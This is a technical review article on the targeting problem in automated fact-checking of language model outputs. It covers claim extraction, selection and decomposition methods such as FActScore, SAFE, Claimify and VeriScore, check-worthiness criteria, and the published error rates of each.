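# The targeting problem in automated verification of model outputs

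## What the targeting problem is

Automated verification uses a model or a program to check text or reasoning produced by a language model, called the generator. A verifier, or checker, accepts or rejects an output or a single claim in it. A critic is a verifier that also locates and describes the error. In self-refinement, a model repeatedly reviews and rewrites its own output. All of these depend on targeting, the earlier decision about which claims or steps to check and how thoroughly. The targeting problem is that errors in claims or steps that were not selected survive, however good the check is.

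Suppose an AI-written market report makes 40 claims, 4 of them false, and its publisher has money to check only 10. A verifier given the sentence "exports rose 12% in 2025" returns a yes or a no. A critic adds that the figure is for 2024, and a self-refining generator revises the sentence. None of them detects or corrects a false claim among the 30 that go unchecked.

If the publisher draws the 10 at random, each claim has a one-in-four chance of a check, so on average one of the four false claims is among them. The average hides a good deal of bad luck. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, give the chance that a random check of b claims out of n misses all f false ones:

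C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

Here C(n, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of n. For the market report, the formula gives 30%. Even if every check gave the right answer, about three publishers in ten would find nothing wrong, and fewer than one in 400 would find all four errors. Longer texts make this worse. Bańka and Chudziak assembled test documents from claims with known labels, with two false claims in each faulty document, and checked five claims per document. Of the faulty documents, 22% passed at a length of 10 claims and 88% at a length of 80.

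Real documents can have a much lower error rate than this example and still pose the same difficulty. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos, split these into 77,272 claims and compared each claim with the company's official filings. The memos averaged 48 to 63 claims, depending on the agent. The filings directly contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, yet 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. The wording of such a claim does not show that it is wrong. One memo on Home Depot listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release reported a rise of 0.8%.

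### Origin in newsrooms

Journalists faced the problem first. In *Turning Computers into Fact-Checkers*, Adair and Yang (2014) described how fact-checkers at PolitiFact and FactCheck.org spent hours each day searching articles, transcripts and advertisements for factual claims, and then hours more researching each claim they chose. With limited staff, fact-checkers often triage claims, for instance by putting the most harmful ones first. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) credits this practice with inspiring the research on automatic ranking.

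That research began with ClaimBuster. Hassan, Li and Tremayne (2015), in *Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates*, asked journalists, professors and students to sort debate sentences into three classes: no factual claim, a factual claim of no public interest, and a claim worth checking. They then trained classifiers on 1,571 sentences whose labels two reliable participants agreed on. The best-balanced classifier found 65% of the check-worthy sentences, and 69% of the sentences it picked were check-worthy. In a later test on a 2016 primary debate, more than 70% of the claims that PolitiFact and CNN chose to check were in ClaimBuster's top fifth, according to the Reuters Institute's *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking*. Adair, Stencel and colleagues report that newsrooms including the Associated Press and The Washington Post began receiving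 its highest-scoring sentences by automated email.

A publisher that can run 10 checks and has 4 unknown errors would most want to know how likely each claim is to be false, but ClaimBuster's criteria for check-worthiness concerned public interest.

Model-written text then multiplied the number of claims to check. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) write in *DeepFact* that a "deep research" report, which an AI agent compiles from many web sources, may contain hundreds of claims, and that verifying one can take hours. They therefore sampled 40 claims per report, by importance and risk, for specialists to label. Judging claims was still difficult, and the specialists, working unassisted and within their own fields, were right on only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers.

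### Three stages at which an error can escape

For a system to catch a false claim, three things have to happen in order. Some process must extract the claim from the text in a form that a checker can judge. Call the probability of this e. The system must then select the claim for checking, with probability s, and the check must reject it, with probability d (for detection). Each probability assumes that the stage before it succeeded, so for errors of one kind the share caught is

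e × s × d

Together, three stages that each work 90% of the time catch 73% of errors. If any one stage never works, they catch none.

Extraction failures are the hardest to notice afterwards. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) examined a fact-checking pipeline that extracts spans of text and then verifies them. Verification reduced errors from combining correct spans badly. But errors that tied evidence to the wrong person or property persisted, because the span that would have identified the right one never reached the verifier.

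A simple rule can cause selection to fail. Citation checkers typically examine only sentences that carry a citation, as Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *DEER*, a benchmark for research reports. For an uncited claim, s is then zero. Their own system covers considerably more claims by tracing uncited sentences back to a source cited earlier in the text. But one of their examples, a sentence asserting that new solar panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, has no source anywhere in the text and belongs to a class that even this system does not check against outside evidence.

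In the final stage, a checker has to find evidence, read it correctly and report what it read. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) followed the evidence for 293 claims through a fact-checker that ran on one small open model. In the condition where evidence was easy to find, the system wrongly marked 34 claims as lacking evidence. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those, and an automatic validation rule overturned its verdict on the other 18. A developer who saw only the final accuracy might well have paid for a better search engine, which would have fixed almost none of these errors.

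Selection is not always the weak point either. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten AI agents that work in a computer terminal. The agents checked their finished work 99.5% of the time, so s was close to 1, but the checks exposed only 61% of the wrong solutions. The agents then repaired about half of these errors. Self-refinement therefore adds a fourth factor, repair, and on these averages roughly three in ten wrong solutions were fixed. An agent that runs the wrong test has arguably made a targeting mistake within the check, and the boundary between s and d depends on how finely one divides the work.

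### Hesitant and confident errors

The formula holds for one kind of error at a time, and both s and d can differ between kinds. For illustration, suppose 25 reports like the publisher's contain 100 errors in total and extraction works perfectly (e = 1). Half the errors are hesitant, meaning the generator hedged or its internal probabilities were low. The other half are confident. The system picks claims that look uncertain, so it selects a hesitant error with probability 0.9 and a confident one with probability 0.1. Its checks reject 90% of the hesitant errors they examine and 70% of the confident ones.

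| Kind of error | Errors | Selected | Caught | Left in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 50 | 45 | 40.5 | 9.5 |
| Confident | 50 | 5 | 3.5 | 46.5 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 44 | 56 |

The system catches 44 errors and misses 56. Of the errors it misses, 83% are stated confidently, compared with 50% of all errors before checking. Checking therefore changes which errors reach readers as well as how many, and here most of the remaining errors have no warning sign.

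With the same budget, a quarter of all claims, random selection would catch only 20 errors, less than half as many as targeting by hesitation. But targeting does slightly worse than random selection on confident errors, leaving between 46 and 47 in the text compared with about 41.

A better verifier would barely help with the confident half of the errors. If the check on confident errors became perfect, the system would catch 1.5 more of them. Raising their chance of selection from 0.1 to 0.5, with the same check, would catch 14 more, but the system would have to run more checks in total or check fewer other outputs. The system's checks rejected 88% of the errors they examined, but that rate is a poor guide to the 50 errors they never examined, because 45 of those were confident.

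People do seem to choose what to check in this way. Luo and colleagues note that professionals concentrate on the parts of an AI output where it signals low confidence. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a case from their own company, which sells the checker the paper evaluates. An AI-drafted message credited a lawyer with an appellate decision, although he had not argued the case and had only written about it. Nothing in the wording hinted at a mistake, and the company sent the message without checking the claim.

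There is also some evidence that the errors left after checking are of a distinct kind. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), the remaining errors were small departures from the guideline, such as a shifted numeric threshold or the wrong strength of recommendation, and none was invented clinical content. The sample contained only five such errors, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

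The example assumes that d is lower for confident errors. This would be true if, for instance, many of them were self-consistent errors, which a model repeats each time it is asked the same question, or if the generator and verifier shared blind spots.

### Error rates

A checker's false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of true claims that it rejects. Suppose a checker examines all 40 claims in the market report, passes 1 of the 4 false ones and rejects 9 of the 36 true ones. Both rates are 25%, yet 9 of the 12 claims it rejects are true, because the report contains nine times as many true claims as false ones. For errors that reach the check, d is one minus the false acceptance rate. Neither rate includes errors that were never selected for checking.

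Hobbs and Hinson report false rejection and false acceptance rates for two commercial models on 29,320 claims with human labels. Each model rejected 11% to 12% of the claims that the source document supported and accepted about 34% of the unsupported ones.

These rates depend on how strict the instructions are. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations. Models reviewed suspected errors in the notes and upheld or rejected each one. With the same model and evidence, changing the instruction raised the share upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. The strict instruction kept false alarms rare but let real errors through. Two clinicians, judging blind, confirmed 32 of the 33 upheld errors they judged. Mixed in with these were 13 suspected errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all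 13 to be genuine failures.

AUROC measures ranking as the probability that a score rates a random wrong item as riskier than a random correct one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The market report has 4 × 36 = 144 pairs of one false and one true claim. A score that rates the false claim as riskier in 108 of those pairs has an AUROC of 108/144 = 0.75.

That figure does not determine how many false claims the publisher's 10 checks will reach. One ranking might put three false claims at the top and the fourth at the bottom, so the checks would reach three. Another might put all four in places 10 to 13, so the checks would reach only one. Both rankings have an AUROC of 0.75.

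### Why not check everything

Cost is one objection to solving the targeting problem by checking every claim with equal care, though it applies more to expert review than to automated checks. Automated checks can be cheap. In the cardiology study, three runs of the checker cost a few cents per question. Because expert review is expensive, the same study recommends reserving it for accepted claims that a second model disputes, which were wrong more than twelve times as often as randomly chosen ones.

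The other objection is false alarms. If a checker with the rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured were applied to all 40 claims of the market report, it would catch between 2 and 3 of the 4 errors and reject about 4 true claims. On a 50-claim memo with an error rate of 1.5%, it would raise about eleven false alarms for every error it caught. Benchmark rates may not carry over to memos, but this rough calculation shows how false alarms can greatly outnumber caught errors when errors are rare. Hobbs and Hinson add that each false alarm takes up an expert's time and makes people more inclined to ignore the checker.

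A more thorough check does not always remove the difficulty. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o judge 697 claims from AI-written news stories, first from memory and then with web search results. Search cut the share of claims the model left unassessed from 45% to 16% and substantially increased correct verdicts. But the share of true claims it wrongly rejected rose from 2.4% to 15%, and the share of false claims it wrongly accepted rose from 5.5% to 13%.

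Much checking also goes to material that was already correct. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that when reasoning models recheck their intermediate results, they mostly confirm them rather than correct them. In *BudgetVerify* (2026), a system learned to choose no check, a light check or a heavy check for each answer to a financial question. It often matched or approached the accuracy of heavily checking every answer, while doing less checking. Skipping the check was often best for answers that were already correct.

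Checking every claim is more attractive when the evidence is limited and the rule for rejection is strict. Luo and colleagues checked every claim against a fixed set of filings and rejected one only when matching evidence directly contradicted it. Human reviewers upheld 94% of the 200 rejections they examined, far more than the arithmetic above would lead one to expect. But the strict rule also left more claims undecided. Between 5% and 11% of claims, or about three to five per memo, remained unverified, and someone still has to decide which of those to pursue.

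## Splitting an output into separate claims

Claim decomposition turns a text into statements that a checker can judge one at a time. It comes before any choice about what to check, so it largely determines e, the extraction probability. A typical system splits the text into sentences, extracts claims from each, rewrites the claims to make sense alone, and removes duplicates. After checking the claims, it combines the verdicts.

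### One passage through every step

Suppose the market report contains this passage: "The trade ministry published its annual review in March. It said that exports rose 12% in 2025 and that lower port fees were the main reason." Suppose also that the review reports export growth of 12% for 2024 and 7% for 2025, and that it does name lower port fees as the main reason.

A program first splits the passage at the full stops, so the second sentence starts with an "It" that refers to nothing. The splitter therefore receives each sentence with a few of the sentences around it. This context is not always enough. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that a bullet about investing in renewable energy could be advice or a report of what a company did, and the splitter may not receive the line that introduces the list.

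Next, a language model extracts simple statements: "It said that exports rose 12% in 2025" and "It said that lower port fees were the main reason". Splitting the first statement further would give "exports rose 12%" and "exports rose in 2025". The original statement is false, but a checker could find support for both parts in the ministry's review, the first in the 2024 figure and the second in the 2025 figure. Splitting has no obvious stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that even a claim that California banned plastic bags can yield the claim that California exists.

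Decontextualization then rewrites each statement so that it stands alone. "It" becomes "the trade ministry's annual review", and "the main reason" becomes "the main reason that exports rose in 2025". The claim also needs the name of the country, which the splitter has to find elsewhere in the report.

If the report's summary repeats the export figure, the system should check it only once. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) compares claims by their embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, and treats two claims as duplicates when their similarity is at least 0.92 out of 1. But two different claims, such as that a man chaired a committee and that he approved a resolution, can score about 0.94. A filter of this kind can therefore delete an unchecked claim, though such cases were rare in the paper's tests.

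The checker accepts the port-fee claim and rejects the export claim. The sentence scores 50% if the system reports the share of supported claims, and fails if the system requires every claim to pass. A writer who wants to correct the report needs the separate verdict on each claim rather than either of these overall results.

### Methods and what they extract

Later methods followed the approach of FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. A language model breaks a biography into "atomic facts", each meant to hold one piece of information, and a checker compares each fact with a trusted source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the source supports. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, added a separate step to decontextualize each fact (rewrite it to make sense on its own) and used Google Search to find evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson's rebuilt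 version of that search has a model write five queries for each claim and keeps the top three results for each query.

Neither method settled how finely to split an output. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites an earlier comparison, led by Miriam Wanner, in which different methods split the same biographies into an average of 20.2 to 32.9 subclaims each. A publisher that could check only 10 subclaims per biography would cover about half of the shorter list and less than a third of the longer one.

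A longer list does not necessarily hold more information, so Metropolitansky and Larson tested the claims themselves. They used 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot and applied three criteria:

- Entailment: if the source text is true, the extracted claim must be true as well.
- Coverage: the claims should include every checkable element of a sentence. For a sentence about a flag with 50 stars and 13 stripes, a claim that it has "numerous" stars and stripes loses both numbers.
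- Decontextualization: adding the missing context should not change the verdict. For each claim they wrote a version with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the results.

They compared SAFE and their own method, Claimify, with VeriScore, which extracts only checkable claims, and DnD, a one-step prompt from Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze's *DNDSCORE* (2024). All four methods used GPT-4o to extract the claims.

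| Method | Claims tested | Entailed by the text | Checkable elements covered | Verdict changed with full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |

For targeting, the coverage column matters most. VeriScore's claims were almost all faithful to the text, but they left out 44% of the checkable elements. SAFE matched Claimify's coverage but produced nearly twice as many claims, partly because it also extracted a lot of uncheckable material. Even with Claimify, about one claim in nine received a verdict that changed once the context was complete (last column), although some of those changes may reflect differences in what the two searches returned. Claimify's developers designed the tests, and GPT-4o did most of the judging, but the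 developers reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of GPT-4o's coverage labels.

Claimify differs from the others mainly in how it treats ambiguity. For example, a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and farming at Company A and Company B could mean that each company had both advances or only one. Claimify tries to resolve this from the surrounding text. If it can't, it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. This avoids checking a claim that the writer never made, but an error in the discarded sentence goes undetected unless the system passes the sentence to a person.

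Adding too much context can also make a claim harder to verify. Gunjal and Durrett consider a claim that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won an athletics medal in 1986. If the claim gives only her name, evidence about another Ann Jansson could appear to support it, but if it also gives her birth date and club, a source would have to confirm those details too, and few would. They therefore propose rewriting claims as "molecular facts". A molecular fact must have the same truth conditions alone as the original claim had in context. Among the rewrites that meet this condition, it is the one that the most documents fully support.

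To measure the harm from excess context, Gunjal and Durrett generated articles that supported a claim's core fact but failed to support one detail that decontextualization had added. The verdict switched from supported to unsupported for 13.4% of all claims with a simple rewriting prompt and for 3.9% with SAFE's prompt. They read these cases and judged that 72.5% and 43.8% of them, respectively, contained unnecessary detail. A correct core fact could therefore look false because of unnecessary detail in roughly 10% of claims with the simple prompt and 2% with SAFE's.

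Wanner and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off with DnDScore, which gives the checker both the bare subclaim and its decontextualized version, and asks it to judge only the subclaim. One biography included the true claim that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career. Decontextualization attached another wrestler's legal name to him, and the ordinary check then rejected the claim, but DnDScore accepted it.

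The choice of method had a large effect on the scores. Wanner and colleagues ran the same checker on the same biographies, written by 12 language models. The checker marked 33.0% of bare subclaims as supported, and 46.0% of the same subclaims after decontextualization. The score rose to 61.5% when they decontextualized each sentence before splitting it and then applied DnDScore. Removing duplicates shrank the basic list from 43 subclaims per biography to 24 but barely changed its score. When they switched DnD's subclaims from bare checking to DnDScore, 97% of the verdicts that changed went from unsupported to supported. They did not compare the verdicts with human labels, so the higher scores are not evidence of greater accuracy. Missing context may have caused many false rejections, or the added context may have led the checker to accept claims it should have rejected.

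### Whether splitting improves the verdict

Early evidence suggested that a good checker could do without splitting. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small model that judges a whole sentence at once. The model matched GPT-4's accuracy on a benchmark of ten datasets at one four-hundredth of the cost. Splitting a biography of 110 to 150 words with FActScore gives 26 to 41 facts, and comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. MiniCheck did rely on splitting during training, however. GPT-3.5 broke claims into facts, and GPT-4 wrote documents that supported either all of the facts or all but one, so the model learned to detect a single unsupported part.

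Splitting can lower accuracy even when every step works as designed, because of how the verdicts combine. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 12% of true claims, about the rate that Hobbs and Hinson measured, and a sentence passes only if all its claims pass. If the mistakes are independent, a true sentence with k claims passes with probability 0.88^k, which is 77% for two claims and 25% for eleven. Real mistakes probably cluster, which would make the drop smaller. Under a majority vote, by contrast, a sentence with one false claim out of three passes even when the checker judges all three correctly.

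Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested what else splitting needs in order to work. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims with a FActScore-style prompt, and had annotators label each sub-claim and mark the relevant passages in news articles. They then set aside the unverified rumours and had Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, judge whether each remaining rumour as a whole was true or false. The results are in macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each verdict and weights the verdicts equally.

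| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, all evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without labels, all evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Splitting clearly helped only when the model was given both the right passages and the right label for every part. That is close to giving it the solution, yet the gain was only six points. With the right passages but no labels, the model did worse than with the unsplit claim. On a second dataset, with neither labels nor matched passages, splitting lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On a third, about COVID-19, the difference was too small to mean much.

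When Akhter and colleagues replaced the correct labels with predicted ones, matching evidence to each sub-claim was important. Labels from Qwen3-14B gave a macro-F1 of 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence, on a smaller test set. They also argue that abstaining on a sub-claim does less damage than labelling it wrongly, but their figures support this only weakly. The predictor that abstained more often led to a slightly lower score, 0.584, and recognised just 4% of the false sub-claims.

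CREDENCE has the strongest results in favour of splitting. Tran and colleagues prompted a model to keep names, numbers and reporting verbs when splitting a claim, and added rules to repair faulty splits. They compared three treatments on five fact-checking datasets, using the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter checker throughout.

| Dataset | Accuracy, unsplit | Split by CREDENCE | Split by FActScore's method |
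|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

The gain on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, is striking, and Tran and colleagues give an example of how it could arise. One claim is that a gene variant raises the levels of two proteins and causes the loss of certain neurons. The evidence supports the rise in both proteins but contradicts the neuron loss. The checker accepted the claim as a whole, but rejected the part about neuron loss when it was checked separately.

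There is reason to doubt that this explains most of the 26 points. Tran and colleagues found that only 12% of the SciFact claims use a conjunction to join distinct assertions, though a sentence can combine assertions in other ways. About two-thirds of the claims are false, so a checker that rejected everything would score 66%, well above the unsplit result. A strict rule for combining verdicts rejects more claims, so it could raise accuracy on such a dataset even if the checker judged the parts no better. In one passage the paper describes a majority vote, which would have accepted the gene claim, but in another it treats a claim as refuted if any part is refuted.

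Results were less favourable for numerical claims. In *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B reasoned through each claim ten times, with and without a set of yes-or-no subquestions. When a trained verifier picked the best of the ten attempts, subquestions lowered macro-F1 from 53.2 to 51.8. When the answer was decided by a vote across the attempts, the score hardly changed (46.2 without subquestions and 46.4 with them).

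Chungkham and colleagues attribute the drop to reasoning drift, in which a model abandons a correct line of reasoning because it misreads evidence. In one case, a model working without subquestions had a source that confirmed a claim about 400 billion Kenyan shillings, but it called the evidence conflicting because another source gave the equivalent sum in dollars. Some subquestions concerned side issues and seem to have encouraged such drift. The average drop was small, at 1.5 points, but it was concentrated in claims whose correct label was "conflicting", where the F1 score fell by five points.

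How finely a system splits may matter more than whether it splits at all. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter splitter with rewards for well-formed claims and for correct verdicts from a particular checker. Across six test settings, the splitter averaged 8.1 subclaims per input and a macro-F1 of 71.8%, compared with 22.9 subclaims and 65.5% for FActScore's prompt. On single sentences from one source, the splitter produced two claims and scored 73%, while FActScore's prompt produced eleven and scored 66%.

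Too little splitting also hurt performance. A method that averaged only 1.7 subclaims scored 65.9% overall, and it identified just 8% of the unsupported responses among the longest ones, compared with 50% for the trained splitter. No splitter did well on the longest responses, where balanced accuracy ranged from 50%, equivalent to guessing, to 56%. Magomere and colleagues' main comparison has no unsplit baseline, so it provides little evidence about whether splitting works better than leaving the text whole.

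On this evidence, splitting helps when a sentence joins several assertions, the system can find separate evidence for each, and the checker is reliable enough that the extra judgements add few mistakes. The splitter must also keep together details that are false only in combination, such as a growth rate and its year. If a claim already makes a single assertion, as most in FEVER do, splitting gains little and a poor splitter can make the results noticeably worse.

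All of these experiments score the verdict on a whole claim or response, but splitting has other uses. A publisher who can run only 10 checks needs separate claims to choose from, and a writer needs to know which figure is wrong. Splitting may be worthwhile for these purposes even where it doesn't make the overall verdict more accurate.

### Errors that lie between claims

Splitting can remove words that determine whether a statement is true. Tran and colleagues found that FActScore's method dropped the "1,000" from a claim about a period of 1,000 years and turned what people "said they thought" into a plain statement of their belief. When it split a sentence about a Facebook post that dated photographs to the 1918 flu pandemic, the resulting claims were less clearly linked to the post. Losing attribution can reverse a verdict, because the post may have made the claim even if the photographs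 are not from 1918.

Other errors remain even when every extracted claim is accurate. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of texts that mislead through the order of events. In one example, Mike was violent towards Amy, they broke up, and she later went out with John. A version that puts the outing first implies that it provoked the violence.

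Zheng and colleagues started from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model rewrote the shuffled events as a continuous story. Reviewers checked a sample of 200 stories and found the events intact in at least 98% of cases at every level of difficulty. A checker had to score the accurate summary higher than the misleading one.

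FActScore had an AUROC of 50.5% on this task, no better than guessing. The same underlying model reached 64.2% when it read the whole text without splitting. Zheng and colleagues then designed DoveScore, which splits the text but also checks the order of events:

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

Here α is the share of claims that describe events, E is the share of event claims that are correct, and D is the share of other claims that are correct. O is one minus the share of event pairs whose order is reversed. Suppose a text has four events and one description, all accurate, but puts the last event first. Three of the six event pairs are reversed, so O is 0.5 and the score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. FActScore would give the text a perfect 1.

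DoveScore's AUROC was 65.3%, far better than FActScore's but only a point higher than reading the text whole, and it did slightly worse than whole-text reading on the subtlest reorderings. Checking the order seems to recover roughly the accuracy lost by splitting. Both results come from GPT-4o-mini, and stronger models may do better at either task.

A misleading story of this kind contains no false claim to select for checking, so even a perfect ranking and an unlimited budget would not expose it. One partial remedy is to extract the relations between facts as well as the facts. Magomere and colleagues' splitter identifies causal, temporal and attribution links in a sentence and tries to preserve them in the claims. But it works on one sentence at a time, with two sentences of context on either side, so it would probably miss a false impression that builds up over a page.

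## Choosing claims that can be checked and that matter

After splitting the output into claims, the system must choose which ones to check. The choice depends on whether evidence could settle a claim, whether an error in it would matter, and whether it is likely to be wrong. A claim can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. In the market report, the claim that the ministry published its review in March is easy to check, but few readers would care if the month were really April. Advice to buy shares in port operators matters a great deal to a reader who follows it, but no source can show it to be true or false. The 12% export figure is both checkable and important, but neither property affects how likely it is to be wrong.

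Many systems merge these questions into one judgement of "check-worthiness". ClaimBuster's top class, for example, combined checkability with public interest. Schlichtkrull proposes that AI agents run fewer evidence searches by skipping claims that have low stakes or are almost certainly accurate, which combines importance with likelihood of error. If a system with a merged label skips a false claim as "not worth checking", a developer can't tell whether the system classified the claim as an opinion, as trivial or as true. This section covers only checkability and importance, because likelihood of error needs its own methods.

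### Filters for checkable claims

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) built the filter in *VERISCORE* because FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". They define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it. They prompt a model to leave out stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, suggestions, advice and instructions, and to ignore listed references. To keep out vague statements, they also require each claim to make sense alone and name the things it refers to. If nothing in a sentence qualifies, the model writes "No verifiable claim".

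One example in the prompt contains a quotation from the basketball player Kevin Garnett, who said that you can't get your youth back, followed by speculation that NBA history might have been different had he played elsewhere. The model should keep the quotation and drop the speculation.

Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 texts to judge which list had the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. As it should, VeriScore's filter also found far more verifiable claims in GPT-4's continuations of passages from non-fiction books (2.31 per sentence) than in stories GPT-4 wrote (0.03). *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure of factuality, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

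A claim can pass the filter and be definitely true or false, yet still be a poor use of a check because the checker can't find enough evidence to settle it. Song and colleagues gave annotators 320 extracted claims with up to ten Google results for each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. The researchers then investigated 15 of the inconclusive claims themselves. Two were too vague to verify, and the full text of a web page confirmed another. For the remaining 12, further searching produced only weak evidence against a single claim.

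### What a wrong exclusion costs

A filter does much more harm by dropping a false factual claim than by letting an opinion through. An opinion that gets through wastes a check and may cause a false alarm, but no later stage checks a dropped claim. The omission doesn't affect the factuality score either, because the score is calculated only from the extracted claims.

VeriScore often drops factual claims, as its low coverage of Copilot's answers showed. Metropolitansky and Larson also checked, sentence by sentence, whether each method's extractions matched human labels. Of the sentences from which VeriScore extracted something, 98% contained a factual claim, but so did 36% of the sentences from which it extracted nothing, compared with about 10% for Claimify. SAFE had the opposite fault, extracting claims from more than 93% of the sentences that contained none.

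Some of this disagreement is probably unavoidable, since people judge borderline cases differently. In the first practice round of labelling, annotators' agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Practice and discussion raised it to 0.72.

Medical answers are affected more because so much of their content is advice. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) had a language model expand 300 doctors' answers from Reddit without changing the recommendations. They then compared three ways of extracting claims and labelled the claims from three of the answers by hand.

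| Method | Claims per answer | Answers with no claims | Valid claims in the hand-labelled sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 0% | 14 of 75 |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 0% | 28 of 39 |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 14.7% | 9 of 10 |

Nearly all the claims VeriScore kept were valid, but it found a third as many valid claims as MedScore did. It found nothing to check in about 44 of the 300 answers, although the researchers assume every answer had at least one verifiable medical claim. Three answers are a small sample, and MedScore's own developers ran the comparison, but the gap in claims per answer was measured across the whole dataset.

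MedScore extracts more claims from the same text, mainly by rewriting it. VeriScore's rule excludes "Take ibuprofen for your pain" because it is an instruction, but the instruction relies on a claim about what ibuprofen does, which a checker can look up. The extraction prompt in the later *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that explain hospital discharges to patients, similarly treats an instruction to take 100 mg of metoprolol once a day, and not to stop suddenly, as two checkable claims. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) keeps hypotheticals by including the condition in the claim, as in a drug that reduces a symptom "when taken with food".

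A filter meant to remove irrelevant claims can also remove relevant ones. Song and colleagues ran SAFE, which includes such a filter, on five texts. The filter removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One of these gave the construction dates of a castle in Sicily, in an answer to a question about beautiful castles.

A safer design labels every claim and keeps them all. The prompt in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical AI evaluation, has a model record each claim's type and whether it is relevant to the question. Disclaimers and pleasantries have their own type. A system can still skip the claims labeled irrelevant, but a person can later sample them to estimate how often the label was wrong.

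### Criteria for importance

Most criteria for a claim's importance come from journalism. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) recounts that the CheckThat! labs, a series of shared research tasks, followed ClaimBuster and released check-worthiness datasets in several languages. Researchers did not agree on a definition of check-worthiness. Metropolitansky and Larson list public interest, potential harm and relevance to a topic among the criteria in use, and regard check-worthiness as subjective.

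Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MEDFACT*, applied criteria of this kind to AI answers to Chinese patients' questions. Their prompt asks a model to consider four things and then answer yes or no:

- Popularity: do people widely share or debate the claim?
- Public interest: would the public want to know whether it is true?
- Impact: would a verdict change anyone's decisions, behaviour or beliefs?
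- Timeliness: does the claim relate to current events, so that it needs a quick verdict?

In one worked example, a patient with gastritis asks about heartburn and nausea. The answer says that drugs such as omeprazole reduce stomach acid and that a hot water bottle on the abdomen can relieve the pain. Only the first claim passes. Yet the patient could try the hot water bottle that evening, whereas the omeprazole claim describes how a well-known drug works.

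*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores AI-written misinformation from 1 to 5 on five dimensions derived from fact-checking practice. Checkability runs from pure opinion to densely packed, falsifiable assertions. Harm runs from no plausible path to harm up to severe, large-scale or irreversible harm. The other three dimensions are signs of a credible source, resemblance to real journalism, and the effort that verification would take. Separate scales preserve distinctions that a single yes-or-no label loses, but the default score averages all five with equal weight. An article that scores 5 for checkability and 1 for harm therefore gets the same total from those two scales as one that scores 1 and 5, though a fact-checker would treat them very differently. The researchers note that organisations may prefer other weights.

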